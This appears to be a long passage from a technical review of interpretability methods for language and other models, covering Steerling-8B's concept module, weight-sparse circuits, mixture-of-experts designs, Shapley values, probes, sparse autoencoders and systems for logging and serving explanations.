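The four measures of interpretability that the researchers tracked also improved with compute. Larger models detected concepts better and kept the known and unknown parts more separate. More training data mainly improved the match between concepts and their labels. The fourth measure, concept contribution, is the share of a prediction that comes from the known and unknown parts combined, rather than from the residual.

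Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is not very informative by itself, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. If a typical chunk had ten labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.003. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' announcement of the model, reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting labelled concepts in new text.

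### What went wrong in the full training run

Pretraining took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors and covered 1.2 trillion tokens. The loss looked normal, but Madsen and colleagues later found four problems.

The researchers gradually raised the average share of masked tokens from 20 to 80 per cent, a schedule that had looked slightly better than uniform masking in small tests. In the full run, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter, because too much of the training used text with hardly any visible words. The known and unknown parts also became entangled in the last third of the run, and the training data contained too little mathematics and code. The model responded poorly to steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the hidden state to push the text towards that concept. About a third of the concepts tested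 never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed.

Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens addressed all four problems. The team returned to uniform masking and added mathematics and code. They penalised overlap between the known concepts and both the residual and the unknown part, which should also reduce the double counting described above. They raised the rate of randomly removing residual values from 10 to 30 per cent so that the model would rely on them less. They also limited each prediction to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones.

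Training also included four short phases for steering, which used text with concept labels on individual tokens. These phases injected a concept's vector and applied two further losses. One rewarded the model for activating the concept, and the other for favouring words that are unusually common in text about it.

| Measure | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
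| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% | 44.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.0% | 44.4% | 49.2% |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The knowledge and mathematics scores recovered well, but the code score remained low, at 8.5 per cent on the programming test HumanEval. Instruction tuning then left the known and unknown parts more entangled than before the repair. Madsen and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that an assistant's answers express concepts differently from ordinary documents. Anyone deploying the tuned model should therefore not rely on measurements of the base model.

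### Turning a concept up

Steering worked, but not clearly better than prompting. A language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for its quality. For steering, the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low, rose from 1.02 after pretraining to 1.15 after mid-training. Putting the concept's name and description in the pretrained model's prompt scored 1.16. Steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text but was much less well written.

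*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) is an outside engineer's account of running the February model. Asked to continue a sentence about the most important thing when renting an apartment, the model wrote about location and amenities. With a concept for landlord and tenant law turned up to 2.0, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At 3.0 or higher, the text broke down into repeated tokens.

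Steering also works differently from the edit in the worked example. To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its vector to the hidden state in several layers before the concept module. Later layers process the change, so it can also alter other concepts and the residual. The exact sum predicts the effect of editing one term only when the others stay fixed, so developers would have to measure the effect of this kind of steering separately.

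### How far behind its peers is it?

Steerling's base model averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size average 57.8 per cent, which puts Steerling about 10 per cent behind in relative terms. According to Madsen and colleagues, the other models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
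| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

LLaDA is the closest match because it is also a diffusion model, and it scores 10 points higher with about twice the compute. Most of its lead comes from mathematics and knowledge, while Steerling is slightly ahead on some tests of everyday reasoning. The gap could come from the training data, the extra compute, the early masking problem or the concept module, and this comparison can't separate them.

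The gap is wider for instruction-tuned models. On six partly different benchmarks, Steerling averages 33.6 per cent and five peers average 45.4 per cent, a relative gap of about 26 per cent. "Competitive" fairly describes the base model given its training budget, but a developer choosing a chat model would notice the difference.

### How much of the answer has a name?

The most important number for an explanation is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts with labels. The published score of 0.876 doesn't give it, because the score counts known and unknown concepts together:

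contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the worked example, this gives 0.96 for "location", but the labelled concept accounts for only 0.25 of that word's logit of 2.6, or about 10 per cent. Using absolute values can also hide contributions that cancel each other. If the known part added 5 to a logit, the unknown part subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the contribution score would be 0.91, even though the residual would equal the entire net logit.

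Morishige measured the labelled concepts separately on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language" and found that they accounted for 7 to 18 per cent at each token. This is an informal result from one short sentence, and Morishige doesn't define the measure, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.876. But it suggests that most of the concept module's contribution may come from concepts that had no name when training ended. With a share of around a tenth, the labelled concepts would give a useful clue to an answer but wouldn't summarise it well.

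The labelled concepts that do appear can also be puzzling. In the same sentence, "Python" mainly activated a concept associated with names for data types in computer code, although "popular" strongly activated one whose top words were "popular" and "famous".

People can try to name the unknown concepts afterwards. In Guide Labs' comparison, most labelled concepts scored about 0.35 to 0.45 for coherence and most unknown ones about 0.20 to 0.30, but the two distributions overlapped substantially. Many unknown concepts may therefore be coherent enough to name. But naming them is the post-hoc work that the design was meant to avoid, and each new name has to be tested. Until an unknown concept has a tested name, it can count towards a measure of how little the model uses its residual, but not towards coverage by concepts that people understand.

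The residual may matter less than its place in the design suggests. Guide Labs reports that removing it from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Models trained without a residual did poorly, but both results could be true if the residual mainly helps the model learn, or if the chosen benchmarks don't need it. The test shows that the known and unknown concepts together are enough for these benchmarks. Testing the labelled concepts alone would require removing the unknown ones as well.

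### Looking up similar training text

Steerling can also show which training passages resemble its output. Madsen and colleagues call this similarity rather than influence because they don't test whether removing a passage from training would have changed the output. They say the similarity is meaningful only if it reflects the model's own representation rather than an outside measure.

The system they built doesn't clearly meet this requirement. A separate model, based on Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 billion parameters, turned each of the 11 billion training chunks into a list of 1,024 numbers. Steerling's own representation of an answer has 4,096 numbers, so before the search, a small network converts it into the list that the embedding model would have produced for the same text. If the network did this perfectly, the search would return the same chunks as one using the embedding model's own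 list, and any difference in how Steerling represents the text would have no effect on the results.

The choice was practical, because the team had already calculated the shorter lists while labelling the data, and even after compression the index takes up about 808 gigabytes. The results can still help a person find a likely source or check a claim. But a matching passage, like a search engine's result, is evidence about the text of the answer, not about how Steerling produced it.

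### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Madsen and colleagues treat a small loss of accuracy as part of making a model interpretable. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, also from June 2026, argues that this loss is avoidable because the trade-off is "an artefact of model design". Its lead author, Pietro Barbiero, gave feedback on the Steerling paper, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

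The theory defines interpretability for a particular kind of user, someone with a fixed vocabulary and limited time to think. It starts from three premises:

1. The model and the user must agree on what each concept means. If a change makes an apple larger in the user's eyes, the model's value for "size" must rise too, though it doesn't matter by how much.
2. Fixing the concepts must fix the output. If a model calls something an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must not change the answer.
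3. The model must combine concepts in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

Developers can turn the premises into penalties during training, which works for any model but only encourages the right behaviour. They can also build the premises into the architecture, which guarantees the behaviour even on unfamiliar inputs. Steerling guarantees through its architecture that the three terms add up, but relies on penalties to keep the labels accurate.

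The argument against a necessary trade-off is that a model can satisfy the premises and still represent any function an opaque model could. A residual can supply what the concepts can't express. Developers then have to shield the interpretable part from the residual and make sure the residual preserves the interpretable part's properties.

By these standards, Steerling falls short on the second premise if the vocabulary includes only named concepts. In the worked example, raising the unknown concept's activation from 0.75 to 1 changes both logits even though "renting law" stays at 0.5. Steerling may also fall short on the third premise, since few people could follow a sum of up to 160 concepts for every token.

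The theoretical argument rules out the claim that interpretable models must always be less accurate. It doesn't show how much accuracy a developer will lose in practice, because a model may be able to represent a good solution that training doesn't find within the training budget. *The Standard Interpretable Model* reports that its own language models match equivalent opaque ones, but these apparently have only about 4 to 10 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of Steerling's size. Results from such small models may not hold for larger ones. Steerling's masking schedule, for example, looked slightly better in small tests but then harmed the full model.

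## Training networks with few connections or separate modules

Steerling's concept module makes the last step of each prediction readable, but the layers before it are as hard to follow as those of any other transformer. Some researchers instead restrict the structure of the whole network, without naming concepts in advance, so that each part has fewer connections or does fewer things. After training, people still have to work out what the parts mean, as with Steerling's unlabelled concepts, but the restrictions are meant to make that much easier.

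### Why ordinary units are hard to read

A single unit, or neuron, in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a network needs to represent more features of its input than it has units, so the features share units.

For example, two units can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the units' values by that feature's numbers, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the units' values are (1, 0) and the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the network correctly detects only A. If A and B are both present, the totals are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects both, but at half strength. Sharing units works well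 when few features occur together, but the first unit's value changes with all three features, so it has no single meaning.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, deliberately produced this kind of sharing. They trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these layers. A typical neuron in the imitation drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron in the imitation helped to predict body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". The experiment shows that squeezing a wide layer into a narrow one can produce unreadable neurons, but it does not show that commercial models acquired theirs in this way.

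Ordinary neurons may also be more useful than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is a tool applied after training that re-expresses a layer's values as a few active features from a much longer list.

### Keeping one weight in a thousand

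In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code, limiting the connections instead of the active neurons. A transformer's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its layers of neurons process each token separately. Both read from and write to the hidden state, whose numbers the team calls channels. Each connection has a weight, and in an ordinary, or dense, transformer almost every weight is nonzero.

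After each training update, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a neuron's four incoming weights are 0.9, −0.6, 0.05 and 0.02 and the program keeps half, they become 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. A connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough. The program keeps all the weights at first, then reduces the number it keeps until it reaches a target, usually halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron that receives input from only a few channels has less opportunity to mix unrelated features.

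The team left one part dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the latest token. People can read this table directly, and it means the model doesn't have to use its few connections to store common token pairs.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so the team looked for the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was earlier assigned a set or a string.

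To find a circuit, a program gives every node an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the hidden state. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, which removes whatever it says about the current input. The program leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

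where c sets the penalty for each node. The team generally accepted a circuit when the task loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.

At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The team also ran the opposite test, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task fell sharply. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least by this method of removal.

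Making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its circuits smaller and its predictions better, because the connections were spread over more neurons and channels.

### How the model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw in full. It works in two steps:

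1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks for the token where the detector was active and copies the recorded type to the current position. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

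Attention gives each earlier token a share proportional to e^(query × key), where the query comes from the current token and the key from the earlier one. In an invented example, the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at each of ten other tokens. The opening mark receives 148 / (148 + 10), or about 94 per cent, of the attention. If +1 represents a double quotation mark, the head passes on about +0.94, and the model closes the string with a double mark.

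The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Only some of these nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training data. A label such as "records the type of quotation mark" may therefore describe what a node does in this task but not everything it does.

### An error predicted from the circuit

In another task, the model must predict whether a list in Python ends with one closing bracket or two. The model detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

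An average is an unreliable way to count brackets. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15 and one when it is below. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the inner list continues until there are 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably close the nested list with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list will probably make the model write two closing brackets where one is needed.

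Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. The error on long lists also appeared in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour outside the task used to find the circuit.

This circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team left out other parts with 1,217 more. They think it would be difficult to trace without knowing the task in advance. The team chose three circuits to study closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

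### Can single weights be explained?

If sparse training separates a model's functions, people should be able to say what a connection is for without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by setting one weight to zero and finding the tokens where the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those tokens, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

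To test the rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. For the "import" weight, restoring it where the rule applied recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25 per cent, and the rule covered no more than half of all tokens. The table shows how many weights had a rule that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

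| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the great majority of all parameters as interpretable, but that total isn't very informative because it includes the zero weights, which do nothing. They argue more persuasively that 15 per cent of nonzero weights explained is a lower bound, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so could not express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best rule about the current token failed badly, but a rule that could refer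 to tokens up to eight positions back passed.

The method also revealed detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron seemed to just detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had different rules, including separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. These rules describe when each weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the third gave a mixed result. Drori then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with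 "he" and "she". Since the program can build a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned, part of the circuit it finds for a real behaviour may also be spurious.

Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to men's names in the full model, but after pruning removed its neighbours, it responded to women's names, with the opposite sign.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two people in the pruning examples were always of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the resulting circuits used this shortcut, so they failed on sentences about two men or two women. The full model was right on about 81 per cent of these sentences, so it must have been using a different method.

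Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but takes no position on whether sparse training is promising. Drori's experiments also removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues at OpenAI set them to their average values. Drori thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have had about 100 nodes, even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". The OpenAI team had already acknowledged that their test was not strict enough to give full confidence. Developers should therefore treat a pruned circuit as a hypothesis and test its predictions on the complete model, as the team did with the bracket circuit.

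### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. The main reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a few nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else.

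Training wastes further computation because the program calculates an update for every weight and then discards most of the results. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the program calculates 10 billion updates for a network with 10 million nonzero weights. Many neurons also stop responding to any input during training.

Gao and colleagues could not get far beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models like these are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones, and hope at best to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, one of the team describes having to train a new model as a drawback they accept in return for clean circuits.

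### Bridges to an ordinary model

The team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' internal values before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. The training objective rewarded accurate translation. It also penalised differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids that began in one model and switched to the other partway through.

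In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They calculated the change that would switch the sparse model's channel for the type of mark from "double" to "single", and sent that change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit made it treat a line beginning with "return" more like one beginning with "while", though the effect was weaker.

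These results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model follows the same steps. The sparse model also plays no part in producing the dense model's output, so using it to explain the dense model is a post-hoc explanation, with the usual risk that the two models differ. The team calls the results preliminary and suggests applying bridges to narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusing a request, because explaining a large model in full would take too many resources.

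### Routing text to experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides the network in a way that suits modern hardware much better. It replaces a layer of neurons with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the token's hidden state, the layer's output is

ω₁f₁(x) + ω₂f₂(x) + … + ω_M f_M(x)

where f₁ to f_M are the experts and each ω is the weight that the router gives an expert. The router scores every expert, keeps the best few and turns their scores into weights that add up to 1. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two places, the first two experts receive weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the others do nothing.

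Developers adopted this design to save computation, but it also leaves a record of which experts handled each token. Training a router only for accuracy does not require it to give each expert a single subject, such as law or cookery, and a model with eight experts must use each of them for many subjects. In an image model with 32 experts, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) found one that processed alligators, limousines and a quilt. The experts became steadily more specialised as their number rose to 1,024.

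The neurons inside an expert may be easier to read than the expert as a whole. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how well a single neuron could detect a concept. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while in dense models single neurons did much worse. Such a test shows that a neuron separates the concept from the other examples used, but the neuron may also respond to something the researchers didn't include.

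### Designing experts for people to read

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) began with small models trained on records of chess games, because a chess position gives an objective check on what a neuron detects. For each of many facts about the board, the researchers found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with very wide layers scored 0.53, while a narrower model and its added sparse autoencoder, with a similar total size, scored 0.45. Limiting the number of active neurons usually helped too, though the strictest limit was not always best.

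A mixture of experts is equivalent to one very wide layer in which most neurons are inactive, so it offers both properties cheaply. The neurons within each chosen expert are still densely active, however. Yang and colleagues made two changes in their model, MoE-X. They used a function that sets every negative value inside an expert to zero, and they changed the router to prefer experts that would have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number as

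D × Φ(μ / σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated average and spread of their inputs, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. For an expert with 1,000 neurons, a ratio of −1 implies about 160 active neurons and a ratio of −2 about 23, so the router would prefer the second.

MoE-X predicted text better than GPT-2, a model from 2019, and its neurons scored higher for interpretability than features from sparse autoencoders. But a model can get a high chess score by having at least one good detector for each fact, even if some of its neurons have more than one meaning. The new routing rule also makes the choice of expert harder to explain, because the router picks the expert that would have the fewest active neurons, and knowing this doesn't help a reader understand how the choice relates to the text.

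Korznikov's team measured the effect of limiting active neurons more directly. A language model described each of 100 neurons from examples, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time for the sparse model and 60.5 per cent for a dense model that predicted stories equally well, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sparse model's layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's, but a dense model of the same width reached 66.7 per cent, so limiting activity mattered much more than adding neurons. The sparse model had only five layers, and its neurons mostly represented simple things such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

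Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, took the opposite approach and increased the number of experts to 262,144 in each layer. Storing that many separate networks would be impractical, so the model builds each expert by combining one part from each of two shared sets of 512. This gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs, so the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. Sharing parts makes the experts less separate, since editing one part would change 512 of them, but the router can still switch off a single expert without affecting the others.

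Park and colleagues used this to remove knowledge of chosen subjects and programming languages, and to reduce toxic output, without harming general performance. This is evidence that related knowledge is concentrated in particular experts. However, Gao, Meng and colleagues warn in their survey of interpretable language models that with so many experts, the router may overuse some and leave others almost untrained. In *A Research Bet on SAE-Like Expert Architectures*, a developer building on Monet calls the whole idea a bet that may fail.

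Before relying on an expert's label, developers should switch the expert off and test the model on both the labelled subject and unrelated ones. If removing the "biology" experts also makes the model worse at chemistry, the label is too narrow. If the model can still answer biology questions that are worded differently, some of the knowledge is stored elsewhere. Developers should also switch off the same number of randomly chosen experts for comparison, because removing any part of a network may make it perform worse.

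## Producing and recording explanations after training

When developers build a model from named, readable parts, their program can log each part's contribution as it computes the output, so they don't have to work out afterwards what those parts mean. They still have to turn the contributions into an answer that a particular person can use, and notice when an update makes that answer wrong. They need separate tools to explain any part of the system that stayed opaque, and those tools give weaker evidence.

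### From contributions to an answer

The bank's explainable boosting machine scores the refused applicant by looking up five numbers and adding them, so the program can log those numbers without further analysis. Whoever writes the letter still has to explain that the −1.3 for late payments is relative to the average applicant. The letter should also list the −0.2 for the combination of debt and late payments separately, because it can't be assigned to either factor alone. A clerk may want all five numbers, while an auditor may want the late-payment term for everyone the bank refused that month.

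People also ask follow-up questions that a letter can't anticipate. *Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a model of a building's electricity use. A language model translates each question into a call to a fixed function, such as one that finds what would change a prediction. Ordinary code runs the function, so the numbers come from the energy model. The best language model chose exactly the right calls for 93 or 94 per cent of test questions, depending on the test set. In the other cases, a user could get a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, so it helps that the system states what it is about to do.

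Three energy specialists answered every test question correctly with the assistant and 93 per cent with a conventional dashboard. But they answered only five questions with each tool, and all three used the dashboard first, so practice could explain the difference.

The bank should save the contributions with each decision, along with the inputs, the cut-off, the text of the letter and the version numbers. Saving everything is less practical for a language model. Steerling can use 160 concepts per token, so a 700-token answer could involve 112,000 concept contributions. Its operator could instead save the prompt, output, settings and model version, and recalculate the contributions when someone asks, as long as it keeps the old model.

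### Shapley values

For an opaque model, developers have to estimate contributions by changing the inputs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between the model's output and a reference output among the inputs. If v(S) is the output when the model knows only the inputs in the set S, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

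where n is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the sum covers every set that leaves out i. The result is the average change from adding input i, over all the orders in which an analyst could add the inputs.

Suppose an opaque model gives a typical applicant, who has no late payments, a score of 1.0. Substituting only the refused applicant's debt ratio lowers the score to 0.4, substituting only their late payments lowers it to 0.2, and substituting both lowers it to −1.2.

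| Order | Change from debt ratio | Change from late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio first | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Late payments first | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1.0 | −1.2 |

The two values add up to −2.2, the difference between the two applicants' scores. But removing the refused applicant's late payments would raise the score by 1.6, from −1.2 to 0.4, not by the 1.2 that the Shapley value attributes to them. The Shapley value is lower because it also averages in the effect of late payments on someone with a typical debt ratio. Shapley values are a reasonable way to share out credit, but the bank shouldn't use them to tell applicants what would happen if their records changed.

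The values also depend on what the analyst substitutes for an "unknown" input. Substituting a typical figure or one from another applicant can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30-year-old accounts. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each added input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so programs often rely on samples or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

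In an additive model without pair terms, the order in which features are added does not affect their contributions, so each feature's Shapley value equals the contribution the model computes for it, measured from the same reference point. Developers can test their explanation software by comparing the two, since any disagreement means that one of the calculations is wrong.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

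A linear probe multiplies a network's internal values by learned weights, adds up the results, and reports that a concept is present if the total passes a threshold. It can detect a concept that the network doesn't use, but it takes little compute and can flag a harmful request before the model starts writing. Probes also tend to improve as models do. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a probe for truth on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model, given a million labels. Training the model as an assistant lowered the error further.

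Unlike probes, which find only concepts that someone has labelled, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns a layer's values into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds the original values by adding up a learned direction for each active entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries. A person or a language model then names each entry based on the text that activates it.

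An SAE can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The fourth recovered 43 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

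The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models and compared them with partly random baselines. Some kept the encoder or the decoder's directions fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
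| Predicting activity from an entry's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a labelled concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The best baseline, which produced the figures for variation and editing, is not completely random. In this soft-frozen version, the learned part of each direction can be up to three-quarters as large as the random part. With completely random directions, the variation accounted for fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but a fully trained SAE scores nearly the same on the usual measures as one whose directions are still mostly random. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs themselves.

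*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt the evaluations. Two of the standard measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. On a concept-detection test, scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the 0.03 gap in the table could be noise. Other researchers defend SAEs for what they can do. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, argues that they can outperform simple baselines at steering a model.

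### Checking built-in explanations with post-hoc tools

Madsen and colleagues, who promote a rival approach, object that a sparse feature may help reconstruct a network's activations without being a unit the network computes with. This is a good reason to confirm the findings of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by changing the model and observing the effect. Even if SAEs are too unreliable to supply explanations, they could still be useful for finding faults in them.

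If the bank's explanation lists three inputs, for example, an analyst can calculate Shapley values for every field the system receives. A nonzero value for postcode would suggest that the explanation is incomplete, and the bank could rerun the system with a different postcode to check. A hospital could train a probe to detect bone spurs in the residual channel of its knee model. If the probe detects them, correcting the named concept may leave the same information active in that channel. An SAE trained on the channel might point to concepts that nobody thought to label. Finding none would be less conclusive, because SAEs tend to miss rare features.

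### X-SYS, an architecture for serving explanations

An organisation also needs software that can deliver explanations while people wait. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, propose a general design based on four requirements, which they abbreviate to STAR. Scalability means serving many users with different needs. Traceability means being able to reconstruct which model, data and settings produced an explanation. Adaptability means adding new methods without rebuilding everything, and responsiveness means answering within about a second, so that users don't lose their train of thought. The design has five components:

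| Component | Job | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Interface services | Present explanations and turn users' actions into requests | The clerk's screen |
| Explanation services | Compute and combine explanations | Reading the terms of a score, or rerunning it without late payments |
| Model services | Give access to a particular version of the model | Running the version that refused the applicant |
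| Data services | Store data and explanations with their versions | The decision log |
| Orchestration and governance | Route requests, control access and keep audit records | Showing applicants only their own records |

The other components send each other requests through the last one, in an agreed format, so the bank could redesign the clerk's screen without changing the explanation software.

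Labarta and colleagues built one system to this design, SemanticLens, which explains image models by searching their internal units and changing them. It does the slow work in advance, such as collecting the images that activate each unit, and leaves only searches and small experiments to run live. In one case, a skin-cancer model misclassified a picture of a melanoma because someone had added the word "regular" to it. SemanticLens identified a unit that responded to text. Users can multiply a unit's activation by 1 + m, with m between −1 and 1. Setting m to −1 switched this unit off, and the model then recognised the melanoma. This shows that the unit caused the mistake on that picture, but not that switching it off would make the model safe in general.

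SemanticLens shows that the design can work in practice. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried it on other kinds of system, measured it under heavy use or shown that it helps designers. In their sample code, a search request identifies a network but has no separate field for its version, and the response doesn't identify the network. Unless every retrained version gets a new identifier, a saved response could be hard to match to the model that produced it.

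### Model cards, system cards and component inventories

A decision log covers individual outputs, while other documents describe the whole model or system, sometimes to meet legal duties. A model card covers one trained model and, according to *MetaGAI* (2026), usually describes its intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations. A system card is meant to cover the model and everything around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that most published system cards still concentrate on the model and leave out components such as access controls and logging. It recommends "living" cards that record each update, much as a software bill of materials lists the parts of a program.

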